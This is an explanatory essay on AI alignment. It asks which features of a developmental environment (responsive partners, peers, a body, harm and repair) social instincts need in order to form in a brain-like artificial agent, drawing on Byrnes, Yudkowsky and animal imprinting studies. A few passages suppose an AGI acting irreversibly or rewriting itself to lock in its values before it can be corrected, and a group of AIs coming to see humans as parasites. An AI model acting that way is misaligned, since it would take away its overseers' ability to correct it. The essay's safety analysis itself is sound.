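# What a developmental environment must contain for social instincts to form in an artificial agent

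## Social instincts and the environment they develop in

A social instinct is an innate drive or reaction concerning other individuals, such as finding a friend's distress unpleasant or wanting the good opinion of someone you admire. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, treats such drives as a source of compassion, friendship, love, spite and the sense of fairness in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). These drives are distinct from the values a person later holds.

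The same social instinct can lead to very different values. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes points out that the wish for approval can make a person honest or ruthless, clean or disheveled, a rigorous philosopher or a good skateboarder, depending on whose approval the person wants. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, tend to copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. If someone enjoys both solitary walks and reading in bed, and their friends admire walks but find books embarrassing, they will come to see the walks as part of who they are and the reading as a lapse. With bookish friends, they would probably see the two the other way round.

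Byrnes's interest in all this comes from a proposal about machines. A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence whose learning and motivation run on algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Engineers might work out how human social instincts operate, weaken or drop the ones nobody wants in a powerful machine (schadenfreude, lust for power), and install the rest. Byrnes puts the hope in a formula that he admits is somewhat oversimplified:

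> appropriate innate social instincts + appropriate life experience = an AGI with prosocial goals and values

Social motivations depend on both the drives and the developmental environment, which is everything a learner experiences and interacts with while those motivations take shape. Byrnes objects to simply raising an AI like a child because kind treatment has nothing to act on if the drives are missing. An agent that has the drives but lacks suitable experience could still become either an honest adult or a ruthless one. Byrnes has spent years studying the drives and thinks it is premature to say much about the environment.

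### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a Steering Subsystem, which does not. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 percent of the brain by volume. Early in life its outputs are close to random, like those of an untrained neural network, but it learns from experience to model the world and make plans. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits were shaped by evolution, and they trigger some reactions directly and send training signals to the Learning Subsystem.

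The most important training signal is reward, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system comes to favor whatever tends to precede a high score. Reward here means a signal inside the brain. Eating cheese causes reward signals in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself is not a reward. *Social drives 1* (2025), also by Byrnes, uses this definition to separate innate drives from desires. An innate drive is a Steering Subsystem circuit that produces reward, and it may not correspond to any familiar concept. A desire is a learned concept, such as world peace or a nap, that came to seem good in itself because it was active just before reward arrived. The brain unlearns desires that don't track a real pattern in the reward.

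In Byrnes's account, squirrels and humans have broadly similar learning machinery, and squirrels end up burying nuts because their Steering Subsystem rewards different things. An essay on his work in the magazine Asterisk cites some supporting neuroscience. Work that Fei Chen and colleagues published in 2023 showed that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem of a mouse hold more than their share of its different kinds of brain cell. If Byrnes is right, that is where one would expect species-specific detail. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. These findings make innate social circuitry in the Steering Subsystem plausible, but they do not test the particular circuits Byrnes proposes, and the essay describes his theory as far from validated in its details.

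### The grounding problem

Suppose an acquaintance, Rita, says something about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid. It stings, and Byrnes thinks the sting comes from an innate circuit in the hypothalamus. But the hypothalamus contains no concept of Rita, politics, or implication. Those concepts are in the cortex, which built them during your lifetime by cataloguing patterns in sensory input, and then patterns among those patterns. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* illustrates the result as an enormous store of unlabeled entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823".

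The genome cannot specify a connection from the neurons that represent Rita to the circuit that produces the sting, because which neurons come to represent Rita depends on a person's experience. If the brain learns the connection, a theory still has to explain where the learning algorithm gets the signal that serves as the right answer. Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like AGI safety* (2022) treats this as a kind of symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the question of how symbols connect to the things they stand for.

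Byrnes's proposed solution relies on predictors he calls Thought Assessors. Each takes input from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem and predicts one specific Steering Subsystem signal, such as the one for fleeing or for crying. When a prediction is wrong, the predictor's connections change so that the same thoughts produce a more accurate prediction next time. The genome specifies the connection that carries each predictor's output, so an innate circuit can respond to a learned concept without having that concept built in.

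Goslings imprint on a conspicuous object 13 to 16 hours after hatching and then follow it around. In Byrnes's sketch of how this could work, a crude image detector in the gosling's brainstem fires at anything roughly mother-like, and the signal trains a dedicated predictor on whatever the gosling is looking at. The predictor stops learning when the critical period ends, and from then on the sight it learned triggers reward for staying close. A gosling that spends those hours near a boot will therefore follow the boot as if it were its mother. Byrnes offers the sketch as practice in thinking about the algorithms and doesn't claim that goose brains work this way, but it illustrates what surroundings can contribute to an innate drive.

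His sketch of small children's fear of strangers uses the same parts differently. An innate detector for adult humans triggers fear by default, and the fear subsides when the learned predictors forecast safety and comfort from a particular adult.

The arrangement also explains how a thought alone can produce reward. A person who knows that a large spider is somewhere behind them feels uneasy without seeing it. If only the sight of the spider triggered the bad signal, closing their eyes would end the fear, and the brain would soon learn to do that. The unease persists because the predictors feed into the reward circuitry itself. Distress about a friend who is suffering in another city persists for the same reason.

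### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes attributes his two main proposed drives to a single hypothetical circuit. Innate detectors respond to the sight, sound, smell or touch of other members of the species and trigger the "social attention reflex", which shifts attention from one's own bodily feelings to the other person for a fraction of a second. The feeling-concepts active in the cortex at that moment are associated with the other person, so predictors that learned to recognize one's own pleasure and pain now respond to what the other person seems to feel. These predictors learn only while attention is on one's own body, because otherwise the brain would gradually train them to stop responding to others.

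Two further variables turn this reading into reward. One registers whether the other person feels like a friend or an enemy. The other is the jump in bodily arousal on noticing them, which tracks how much seems to be at stake; a boss and a neighbor may both count as friends, but the boss's mood has more effect. Byrnes draws all this as a wiring diagram. As arithmetic it comes to roughly

> reward ≈ *f* × *a* × *p*

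where *p* is the pleasure (positive) or displeasure (negative) the other person seems to feel, *f* is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and *a* is arousal. With *f* below zero, an enemy's pain becomes pleasant. An AGI designer could try to keep *f* positive at all times, though Byrnes worries that leaving out a major human emotion altogether might damage the machine's reading of other people's feelings.

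Byrnes uses the term "Sympathy Reward" for the reward people get when friends and admired people seem to be doing well, and the punishment they get when those people seem to be suffering. It motivates helping, but it equally motivates anything else that stops the unpleasant signal, and looking away is often easiest. A person can also come to regard the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as not quite a person, or decide that the sufferer is really fine. The drive can also be triggered by mistake, as when someone worries about the welfare of a teddy bear. Byrnes thinks the puzzle is why people ever keep paying attention to a suffering friend, and part of his answer is the other social drive he describes.

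Approval Reward is the reward you get when friends and people you admire feel good about you, with a matching punishment when they feel bad about you. It needs no extra mechanism, because the social attention reflex fires repeatedly when somebody speaks to you or holds your gaze, and the feelings it picks up then are likely to be about you. Byrnes traces three kinds of behavior to it: seeking credit and avoiding blame, wanting people to like you, and following the norms of people you look up to. At best this is a wish to be useful, but it can also produce flattery, lying and jockeying for credit. Since imagined approval is also slightly rewarding, you get into the habit of picturing how you look to others, which Byrnes takes to be the root of pride. It also makes you somewhat reluctant to break a norm even when nobody will find out.

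Some people are compassionate but indifferent to praise, and others want praise but have little compassion. Byrnes attributes both drives to one circuit and explains the difference by when it fires. In his account, someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but barely reacts to a person glimpsed across a room gets most of their social reward when others are paying attention to them, and so ends up wanting admiration more than they want others to be happy. His examples involve differences in innate reactivity. The same reasoning should apply to differences in surroundings, though that is an extrapolation. A learner whose partners only ever addressed it directly would get little practice at caring about people who are not thinking about it.

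Byrnes is confident that innate social circuits exist but much less sure of the specific ones he proposes, which he calls new, speculative and at best oversimplified. Nobody has found the "friend" and "enemy" neurons. When a reader of *Social drives 1* suggested psychological experiments to test the theory, Byrnes replied that he could easily explain either result, so evidence from human behavior will not do much to confirm or refute the details. Some researchers doubt that a dedicated circuit is needed. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that basic empathy arises naturally from the way brains learn to predict reward and did not have to evolve as a special ability for its social benefit. Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains readily learn to feel differently about things that resemble each other, like tofu and feta, so any accidental overlap between my pain and yours would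 not last. If Millidge is right, a learner might acquire some empathy without its designers building in a drive for it.

### What can form when the drive is innate

Even when a drive is innate, three things can form during development, and the environment may matter for one but not another.

A social drive has to connect to the right triggers. According to Byrnes, a newborn's laughter circuit responds to a hint of danger in a safe setting, such as tickling, and years later the same circuit responds to jokes. Similarly, Sympathy Reward requires recognizing distress in all its forms, in everyone who can suffer.

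The drive also varies in strength, both overall and toward particular people. Experience affects its strength toward particular people, since it determines who feels like a friend and whose moods seem important. Whether experience affects overall strength is less clear. Byrnes attributes most personality differences between adults of the same culture to innate variation, citing research on heritability. But that research compares people who had broadly ordinary childhoods, so it is a poor guide to a learner who had a very strange one. Experience may matter more in birds. A commenter on *Intro to brain-like AGI safety* recalls studies, going back to Eckhard Hess, in which goslings that ran more toward the imprinted object later followed it more strongly.

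Finally, the agent develops habits and values that build on the drive. The environment's influence is easiest to see at this stage, and perhaps easiest to undo. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after its childhood, so Byrnes expects it to lose habits that the wider world does not support. He still thinks early experience matters, because the AGI might act irreversibly or modify itself before later experience corrected it.

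A six-year-old girl, for example, starts school and sits beside a boy who goes silent when he is upset. At home, upset people cry, so at first his silence means nothing to her. After a few weeks it makes her uneasy, because her sympathy has acquired a new trigger. Once the two become friends, her sympathy for him grows stronger, and his silences bother her far more than another child's tears. What she does about her unease depends on the children around her. If the older children she admires are kind to him, she may get into the habit of keeping him company at lunch, and in time think of herself as someone who looks after people. If they mock him, she may move to a table where she cannot see his face. Her sympathy has the same trigger and strength in both cases, but she grows into a different person depending on how the older children treat him.

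### Six candidate components

What would an artificial learner's surroundings have to contain for all three to go well? Human childhoods suggest six components. Ordinary childhoods supply them all together, though, so watching children grow up normally cannot reveal which ones do the work, and Byrnes himself suspects that watching people could replace most of the interacting. The list is a hypothesis to be tested:

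- **Contingently responsive agents** are partners whose responses depend on what the learner has just done.
- **Joint attention** means that two individuals attend to the same thing while each is aware that the other is attending to it too.
- **Affective feedback** consists of other individuals' emotional expressions, especially those that the learner's own acts cause.
- **Peers of similar capability** are companions whom the learner can neither easily dominate nor simply depend on.
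- **Opportunities for harm and repair** are chances to hurt someone or damage a relationship, and then to put it right.
- **A physical or simulated body** gives the learner needs and feelings of its own, which on Byrnes's account are what its predictors must learn from before they can register anyone else's.

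## Proposals to raise an AI like a child

The plan to educate a machine like a child is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it, instead of simulating an adult's mind. He hoped the program would be easy to write, because he guessed that a child's brain resembles a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He assumed the teaching would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

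Turing expected his machine to have no legs and possibly no eyes, and he joked that it could not go to school because the other children would make fun of it. The example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, convinced him that none of this mattered as long as teacher and pupil could communicate in both directions. Of the six components, he insisted on a responsive partner and gave up peers and a body. Keller is weaker evidence than he supposed, because she had a body, a family and a human brain, and she could see and hear until she was 19 months old.

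Later writers shared Turing's faith in education. Bieger and colleagues wrote in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015) that whether an adaptive system grows up to be a good citizen will depend largely on its experience and upbringing. The proposals since then disagree mostly about how much must be built into the system before teaching starts.

### Human-like drives and a human family

In 2017, David Jilk and three colleagues considered an AGI that imitates the essential computations of human cognition. They suggested that drives promoting social interaction might be essential to its intelligence as well as its friendliness. They would build in these drives first and then raise the system among people, which is close to Byrnes's formula of innate instincts plus life experience.

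In a later essay, *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, Jilk defends the approach as a familiar risk that is preferable to an unknown one. People have raised children for millennia and psychologists have studied them for a century, whereas nobody has experience with the moral development of an alien architecture.

Experience raising children is only useful if the machine resembles a child in the ways that matter. Byrnes argues that if an AGI fell within the human range in every respect, you could predict its behavior by looking at people. But engineers will probably copy the instincts incompletely, and the AGI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. Designers would therefore need a textbook on how instincts and experience combine, and nobody has written one. A commenter on Jilk's essay adds that a mind could be very close to human and still be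 paranoid.

One of the 2017 co-authors has since given up on the approach and now doubts that anyone will manage to copy the instincts, and points out that people who have them still join in atrocities when their peers do. Byrnes is more hopeful. He thinks a loving family would probably work for an AGI with the right drives, but doubts that it is necessary or practical, and suggests such a machine might learn mostly from video.

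### Viteri and Byrnes on nature and nurture

Scott Viteri, writing when GPT-4 was new, argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, nurture (the training data and procedure) matters more than nature (the chips, network architecture and basic learning rule). One of his reasons is the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods with plenty of computing power tend to beat knowledge that programmers build in by hand. Another is that minds that work well seem to converge. Different image-recognition networks develop similar curve detectors, and Viteri expects values to converge too, since they are made of concepts. He expects that octopuses who invented modern AI would have reasonably human values, because they would have needed factories, supply chains and cooperation on a huge scale.

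Viteri doesn't think this pressure will make the first powerful AIs kind, because they could become dangerous long before they became wise. He therefore wants alignment researchers to act like good parents. In what he calls the kindergarten phase, several language models exchange messages while each also trains on internet text. Each model has information that would help the others predict their own text, so a dishonest or long-winded model loses its conversation partners. This gives the learner peers, responsive partners and a consequence for dishonesty, though Viteri describes no way to win a partner back. He considers it irrelevant whether the learner has a body.

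Byrnes replied that Viteri had assumed, without noticing, that a great deal was innate. An AI living in a family's house might wander around until it found a chessboard and then play chess against itself for ten years, but this would be nothing like a childhood. Children play together because they want to, which Byrnes attributes to an innate play drive. An AI could have a human-like childhood only if its programmers gave it that drive.

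He also objected to Viteri's reliance on prediction. A model that learns to predict the next moment of a video of family life will produce the words "I'm hungry" when a person in the video would probably say them. If the model also has a hunger signal of its own, it will learn to ignore that signal because it doesn't help predict the video.

Viteri conceded that programmers must put something in, but he thinks they need only shape how the model interacts with its surroundings and let it learn the rest. He also pointed out that GPT-4 contains many human concepts without ever having controlled a body. Byrnes replied that GPT-4 got them by imitating an enormous amount of human writing, which no child does.

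### Rewriting the training data

Developers usually pre-train a language model to predict the next piece of text, then train it to behave. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that values added at the end are easy to remove. They propose using an existing model to rewrite the pre-training text so that the new model reads everything as the experience of a single "I". *Moby Dick* would open with the narrator saying that it is reading *Moby Dick* today, and a lesson on forestry would come from a kind grandfather who also talks about stewardship. The training would introduce simple definitions of honesty early and ethical dilemmas in journalism and medicine much later.

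Aydin and colleagues believe that people acquire empathy and trust by taking part in interactions, not just by watching them. Yet the "I" in their corpus never takes part in any, because the dialogues are scripts that the model is trained to predict. If the model predicts that the "I" will insult the grandfather, the grandfather's next line stays the same. Such scripts could depict all six components without supplying any of them. The proposal is meant to prompt thought and includes no experiment, so whether depiction is enough remains open.

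Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, like the early start but want values that a computer can check. They write each ethical property into a list, give it a priority, and mark whether it is a strict rule. A program then counts how many properties each possible action violates at each level of priority. Writing V for that count, the rule is

> prefer *a* to *b* if V(*a*) < V(*b*) at the highest priority where the counts differ

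In the example, protecting life has priority 100 and truthfulness has priority 50, so if an attacker asks where someone is hiding, the program chooses to lie, although no rule mentions attackers. The program ranks any action that breaks a strict rule below every action that doesn't. When two actions tie at every level, the program reports that it cannot decide, and a teacher can supply a new example or property.

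Drechsler and Plump have written this comparison in the programming language C, but the loop that would feed its results back into training is still a sketch. Unlike a script, the checker responds to what the learner proposes to do, but the result neither hurts nor pleases anyone. The checker also relies on something else to describe the situation correctly, so it will approve manipulation that is labeled as honest advice.

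### Staged autonomy and groups of agents

Chirag Shah (2026), in *Raising AI*, borrows a different idea from parenting, the gradual release of control. In his first stage, Conformity, people give a system strict rules while its abilities are narrow. In the second, Consultation, they explain and negotiate as those abilities broaden. In the third, Collaboration, they work as partners with a system that has overtaken people in some areas. Shah says explicitly that he is not claiming AI is a child. His stages give overseers a schedule for loosening control, but in his own summary of the book he does not explain how the system would come to care about them. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, also recommends looking to caregivers for help with alignment.

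Softmax's mission statement, *scaling alignment*, describes training agents together, without parents, in simple game-like worlds where each has to find its role while all the others do the same. Softmax is a startup run by Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch. In Cogs vs Clips, a game described in Deep Tech Week's *Softmax* entry, teams compete for territory and agents take on roles such as miner and scout. Softmax hopes that small groups will learn to share goals because they depend on each other, and will then combine into larger ones. Humans join at the end. The mission statement mentions no innate social drives and reports no results.

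A commenter on the LessWrong post *alignment first intelligence later* objects that human groups also align in this way and have produced Stalin and Mao. The commenter also worries that a well-aligned group of AIs might come to see humans as parasites. Softmax's program makes that worry more serious because its agents would spend their whole development learning to get along with other agents before they had any reason to care about people.

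The table lists what each proposal provides. A dash means that its proposer doesn't mention the component.

| Proposal | Responsive partners | Joint attention | Affective feedback | Peers | Harm and repair | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | human teacher | – | reward and punishment | dropped | – | dropped |
| Jilk | human caregivers | – | implied by caring home | – | – | – |
| Viteri | other models | – | – | other models | harm only | dropped |
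| Aydin and colleagues | scripted | – | scripted | scripted | – | – |
| Drechsler and Plump | automatic checker | – | – | – | – | – |
| Shah | human overseers | – | – | – | – | – |
| Softmax | other agents | – | – | other agents | competition | game character |

Nearly all of these proposals include some kind of partner for the agent, and none mentions joint attention. Robotics researchers are more likely to require that the agent have a body. For example, *A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* describes an embodied agent that acquires prosocial abilities in stages, and presents simulations in which expectations from one helpful behavior carry over to another.

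### The Detached Lever Fallacy

Shah calls parenting a proven method for producing capable beings whose values nobody can program directly, but all of the proof comes from human children. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, warned in 2008 against applying the method to machines. His *Detached Lever Fallacy* is named after a science-fiction plot in which a captain captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. He pries the control lever off its bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality, the lever would do nothing, because the machinery it controlled was still in the alien ship.

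Applied to children, the argument goes like this:

1. People notice what varies. Parents treat their children differently, while the brain machinery that responds to the treatment is hidden and nearly always there, so the treatment gets the credit.
2. Returning kindness for kindness is a conditional response, which takes more machinery than an unconditional one. An animal that grows thick fur only in the cold needs a way to grow fur, a way to sense cold, and a link between the two.
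3. Evolution built the machinery for this response into humans. Other minds don't automatically have it, and sending a lizard to college will not educate the lizard.
4. An AI has such a response only if its designers deliberately give it one.
5. Loving parents will therefore not make an AI kind if its designers left the response out. An AI that only wants paperclips will still only want paperclips.

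The first three premises hold up well. Yudkowsky supports the third with the example of creole languages, which develop when children who grow up hearing a jumble of words without proper grammar come to speak a language with proper grammar, so they must be doing more than copying.

The fourth premise is less plausible now. Yudkowsky pictured programmers writing out emotional reactions line by line, but a language model can learn from its training text how people respond to kindness or insults. Designers can therefore give a model responses they never specified. This doesn't restore the case for upbringing, because the model has these responses before anyone treats it kindly.

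Yudkowsky also claims that unconditional kindness would be easier to program than kindness that depends on good parents. This is doubtful for a brain-like AGI, because even unconditional kindness runs into the grounding problem.

People sometimes raise a wolf or a chimpanzee from birth in a human home, with affection and firm rules. As Byrnes notes, the stories often end with terrible injuries. If upbringing were enough, the animals should have turned out much like the family's children, so the cases support Yudkowsky. But they are imperfect evidence. Wolves have plenty of social instincts, which suit life among wolves, so their behavior illustrates the effects of mismatched drives rather than absent ones. A chimpanzee is also much stronger than a child, so its bad temper does more damage. People are also less likely to tell stories about the animals that never hurt anyone.

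Byrnes has a cleaner comparison, which keeps the body and species the same. If engineers copied a sociopath's brain and raised the copy in a loving family, Byrnes would expect the copy to be a sociopath too. He cites twin and adoption studies in which antisocial personality depends substantially on genes and, outside cases of abuse and neglect, hardly at all on parenting.

All six components are levers in Yudkowsky's sense. A playmate's tears, for example, can only change a learner that has an internal response to them. If an experimenter removes the tears from the environment of a learner without that response, the experimenter will see no difference and could wrongly conclude that tears never matter.

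### Wash-out and lock-in

Even with the right drives, the effects of a good childhood might not last. Byrnes starts from the view that designers should mostly forget about the childhood environment. Parents often shape a child who lives at home, but after moving to a distant city, the child settles over the years into whatever habits and beliefs fit best. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI, which also keeps learning, to do the same. Even Jilk, who wants to give an AGI a careful upbringing, thinks it could, and probably would, change the goals its teachers gave it.

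Byrnes considers this picture too simple because adults from radically different cultures and religions still have different ideas of a good life. Given unlimited time, they might all drift toward whatever suited them, but an AGI might act irreversibly or modify itself before it did. Code is easier to edit than a brain, so an AGI that still craved one person's approval at the end of its childhood could rewrite itself to make the craving permanent.

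How long the effects of a childhood last probably depends on what it formed. Later learning is most likely to overwrite ordinary habits. A predictor that stops learning after a critical period, like the one in Byrnes's sketch of the gosling, would keep its early trigger whatever happened later. Designers can decide whether to include critical periods and whether to let an artificial learner edit itself, so they have some control over how long its childhood matters. Making the effects permanent would also preserve any mistakes in the upbringing.

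## What it means for a component to be necessary, sufficient or part of a minimal set

Whether an artificial learner needs playmates or a body depends on the learner, what counts as success, and what else is in its surroundings.

The same environment can determine the outcome for one learner and have no effect on another. *Experiential Canalization of Behavioral Development* (Gottlieb, 1991) describes a strain of laboratory rats prone to high blood pressure. Pups of this strain develop the condition if their own mothers nurse them, but not if ordinary rat mothers do. Ordinary pups don't develop it with either kind of mother.

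Success means meeting an outcome criterion, a behavior or motivation that the experimenter fixes in advance. Approaching a crying partner is an easy criterion. Helping when nobody is watching and the help requires the agent to give up something it wants is a harder one, and the agent may need more from its developmental environment to meet it. The background is everything the experimenter leaves unchanged, including the length of training and features of the world that nobody listed.

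Given a learner, a criterion and a range of backgrounds, the definitions are short:

- A set of components is *sufficient* if the learner meets the criterion whenever it grows up with that set, in every background in the range.
- A sufficient set is *minimal* if no smaller part of it is sufficient.
- A component is *necessary* if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set.

Real learners vary from one run to the next, so an experimenter would replace "meets the criterion" with something like "meets it in at least 95 runs out of 100".

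Calling a component necessary only makes sense if at least one set of surroundings produces the outcome for that learner. If the designers left out the social drives, no surroundings will produce it, so there are no minimal sufficient sets. Every component then counts as necessary, because it trivially belongs to all of them.

Epidemiologists think about disease in much the same way. Smoking causes lung cancer in combination with other factors that make a person susceptible, and more than one combination can cause it. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, treat each combination as minimally sufficient and point out that a factor may belong to one, several or all of them. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Philosophers still disagree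 about how strictly to define redundancy, and Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *A New Minimality Condition for Boolean Accounts of Causal Regularities*, argue for a stronger requirement.

### An example with two minimal sets

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a learner comes to comfort others only if it can perceive their distress (A) and also has regular company, either from an adult (B) or from other young learners (C). In symbols:

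> outcome = A and (B or C)

| Components present | Does the learner comfort others? |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes |
| A, B | yes |
| A, C | yes |
| B, C | no |
| A only | no |
| B only | no |
| C only | no |
| none | no |

The minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. A is in both, so it is necessary, while B and C are not.

An experimenter who starts with all three components and removes one at a time will find that A is necessary and that removing only B or only C changes nothing. A designer who therefore leaves out both B and C will get a learner that never comforts anyone. In general, removing components prevents the behavior from developing if it takes at least one member out of every minimal set. Adding a single component to bare surroundings is also misleading, because no component has any effect alone, so even A looks useless.

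Ducklings provide a real case of "B or C". Mallards hatched in an incubator without a mother still approach a mallard hen's call rather than a wood duck's. Gottlieb found that this preference depends on calls they hear before hatching, which can be their own or their siblings'. When he prevented them from hearing either, they became as responsive to hens of other species as to their own. Silencing only the duckling, or only its siblings, should leave the preference intact.

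Lickliter and Gottlieb (1985), in *Social interaction with siblings is necessary for visual imprinting*, let day-old ducklings follow a stuffed mallard hen for half an hour. One and two days later, the ducklings preferred her to a stuffed redhead, another species of duck, only if they had also had contact with siblings. Learning to recognize a mother by sight therefore required both the hen and the siblings, so they belong to the same minimal set.

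How important a component seems also depends on how common its partners and alternatives are, which Rothman and Greenland count among the main lessons of their model. In the example, suppose every learner has A and 90 percent have C. All the learners with B succeed, and so do 90 percent of those without it, so B appears to add 10 percentage points to the success rate. If only 10 percent have C, B appears to add 90 points, even though B and the learners' needs are the same.

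### Dose, timing and harm

The example treats a component as either present or absent, but a small amount may be enough. Greenough, Black and Wallace (1987), in *Experience and Brain Development*, review evidence that relatively small amounts of normal vision can protect a young animal against the effects of later deprivation. Grover Whitehurst, writing for the think tank Brookings in 2018, proposes a similar threshold for children. In his "good-enough" model, nearly all children who get more than a minimum level of early stimulation develop normally, and extra stimulation soon brings little further benefit. If he is right, halving a component might have no effect even though removing it would do serious harm.

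A moderate amount of a component can also be better than either extreme. In hormesis, a small amount of something harmful does good, and *Strengthening through adversity* applies this idea to childhood. The best amount of a component like opportunities for harm and repair may be well below the maximum.

The timing of an experience can matter as much as its amount. A mallard has to hear the embryonic calls before it hatches, because afterwards they have no effect. In ordinary kittens, covering one eye has its greatest effect in the first two months of life and a negligible effect if it begins after three or four. But kittens that spent their first six, eight or ten months in the dark were still highly sensitive, apparently because the lack of visual experience had prolonged the sensitive period. An experimenter who withholds a component for a while and then restores it could therefore see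 a full recovery in one learner and none in another, depending on what else each had experienced by then.

This is another reason for caution about Turing's example of Helen Keller. If human development resembles the kittens' in this respect, her early months of sight and hearing may have contributed a good deal to her later development.

Adding a component to an environment can prevent an outcome. In *Species-specific auditory preference of bobwhite quail chicks*, Lickliter (1989) gave incubator-reared quail chicks a choice between a mother's call and a group of chicks their own age. Chicks that had lived in relative isolation strongly preferred the call, but chicks that had lived with siblings did not. Whether the siblings did harm depends on the criterion, since a chick that prefers familiar company to an unfamiliar call may be developing well.

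Covering one eye of a kitten or monkey damages that eye's vision far more, and for longer, than covering both. Connections from the two eyes compete for space in the visual cortex, so when only one eye receives light, its connections take over space from those of the covered eye.

Such cases break the assumption that adding a component never prevents the outcome. Under that assumption, an experimenter can confirm that a set is minimal by removing its members one at a time and checking that the outcome fails each time. Without it, that test is not enough, because the outcome might still occur when two members are removed together. Any claim that a set is sufficient also has to specify what must be absent.

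*Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* distinguishes neglect, in which a caregiver fails to supply input that the infant's brain relies on, from abuse, in which the caregiver supplies input that does damage. Removing an abusive caregiver without providing another would end the abuse but could also leave the infant without the input it needs.

### The argument from human childhood

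Most lists of what an artificial learner needs, including the six components, rest on an argument like this:

1. Nearly all children grow up with playmates.
2. Nearly all children develop working social instincts.
3. Therefore children need playmates to develop them.
4. Therefore an artificial learner with similar instincts needs playmates too.

The first premise can be false for a component that seems universal to people in one culture. Byrnes suspects that educated Westerners overrate explicit teaching, which the anthropologist David Lancy describes as rare in most societies. If most children never get explicit teaching, it cannot be necessary for an outcome that nearly all of them reach.

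Even when both premises are true, the third step doesn't follow. Nearly all children also grow up with gravity and fingernails, which doesn't show that either is necessary for social instincts. To show that playmates are necessary, you would have to compare children who have them with children who don't. If the children without playmates developed normally, playmates would be unnecessary for them. If they didn't, you would still have to rule out everything else missing from their lives as the cause. And if parents and playmates can substitute for each other, as B and C can in the example, neither is necessary, even though most childhoods contain both.

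The fourth step also changes the learner. An artificial learner may have a functional substitute, which plays the same role in development as a component without resembling it. For instance, Byrnes suggests that designers could label the people in a video to tell an AGI whom to admire, which no parent can do. An artificial learner may also lack a response that the component depends on, as did the ordinary pups whose blood pressure stayed normal whichever mother nursed them.

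The argument shows that the whole package is sufficient for most human children, but a list drawn from it may overlook parts that matter. Gottlieb cites an experiment by Josh Wallman on chicks that could not see their own toes during the first two days after hatching. These chicks later stared at mealworms, which chicks normally eat. Few people would list a view of its toes among the things a chick needs, and a list for an artificial learner could easily have similar gaps.

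### The expectable environment

In the 1930s, the psychoanalyst Heinz Hartmann used the term "average expectable environment" for the ordinary conditions that nearly all newborns encounter and are already equipped for. The developmental psychologist Sandra Scarr later used the idea to make a much stronger claim, that environments within the normal range are "functionally equivalent", so differences between them do little to make children turn out differently. Critics, including Diana Baumrind, argued that differences between ordinary parents do matter. *Beyond Adversity*, a 2026 review, still uses the idea, treating inconsistent, unpredictable or insufficient caregiving as a possible departure from the expected environment.

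What it means for a brain to "expect" something is clearest in vision. Greenough and colleagues distinguish two ways in which experience changes the brain:

- *Experience-expectant* learning uses information that has been available to nearly every member of the species throughout its evolution. The young brain produces more connections than it can keep, and experience determines which survive.
- *Experience-dependent* learning stores information particular to an individual's life, such as where food is or what a neighbor is like. The brain forms new connections in response to events, and can do so in adulthood.

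When a kitten's eyes open, slightly less than half the neurons in its primary visual cortex respond selectively to the orientation or direction of movement of what it sees. After several weeks of ordinary light, nearly all are sensitive to orientation. Without patterned light, the neurons gradually lose the tuning they had. Greenough and colleagues think this dependence on experience evolved despite the risk of permanent damage because the genes need to supply only a rough outline, which experience can refine into something better.

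Laboratory rats illustrate experience-dependent learning. Rats that grow up in groups, in large cages full of changing objects, have 20 to 25 percent more connections per neuron in the upper visual cortex than rats that grow up alone in bare cages. They are also better at mazes. But in a 1952 experiment, rats that lived in small cages inside the large one and could only look at the objects gained little. This casts doubt on Byrnes's hope that an AGI could learn mostly by watching people, although mazes test something very different from social motivation.

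Imprinting, as Byrnes sketches it, is experience-expectant because the gosling's brain relies on a mother turning up. Friendships with particular people would mostly be experience-dependent. An artificial learner has no evolutionary history, so it will rely on a caregiver in this way only if its designers copy a mechanism that relies on one. They could avoid this reliance by storing the mechanism's finished result in the learner, or by letting the mechanism wait as long as necessary for a caregiver.

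The learner can also supply part of its own expected environment. Duck embryos, for example, make the calls they need to hear. Greenough and colleagues suggest that if babies have an innate tendency to smile and make noises, it may prompt adults to use the kind of speech that babies learn from best. An artificial learner that never does anything to attract a response might miss experiences that its designers expected caregivers to provide.

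Gottlieb distinguishes three roles that an experience can play:

- *Inducing*: without the experience, the trait never appears.
- *Facilitating*: the experience affects when the trait appears.
- *Maintaining*: the trait is already there, and the experience keeps it going.

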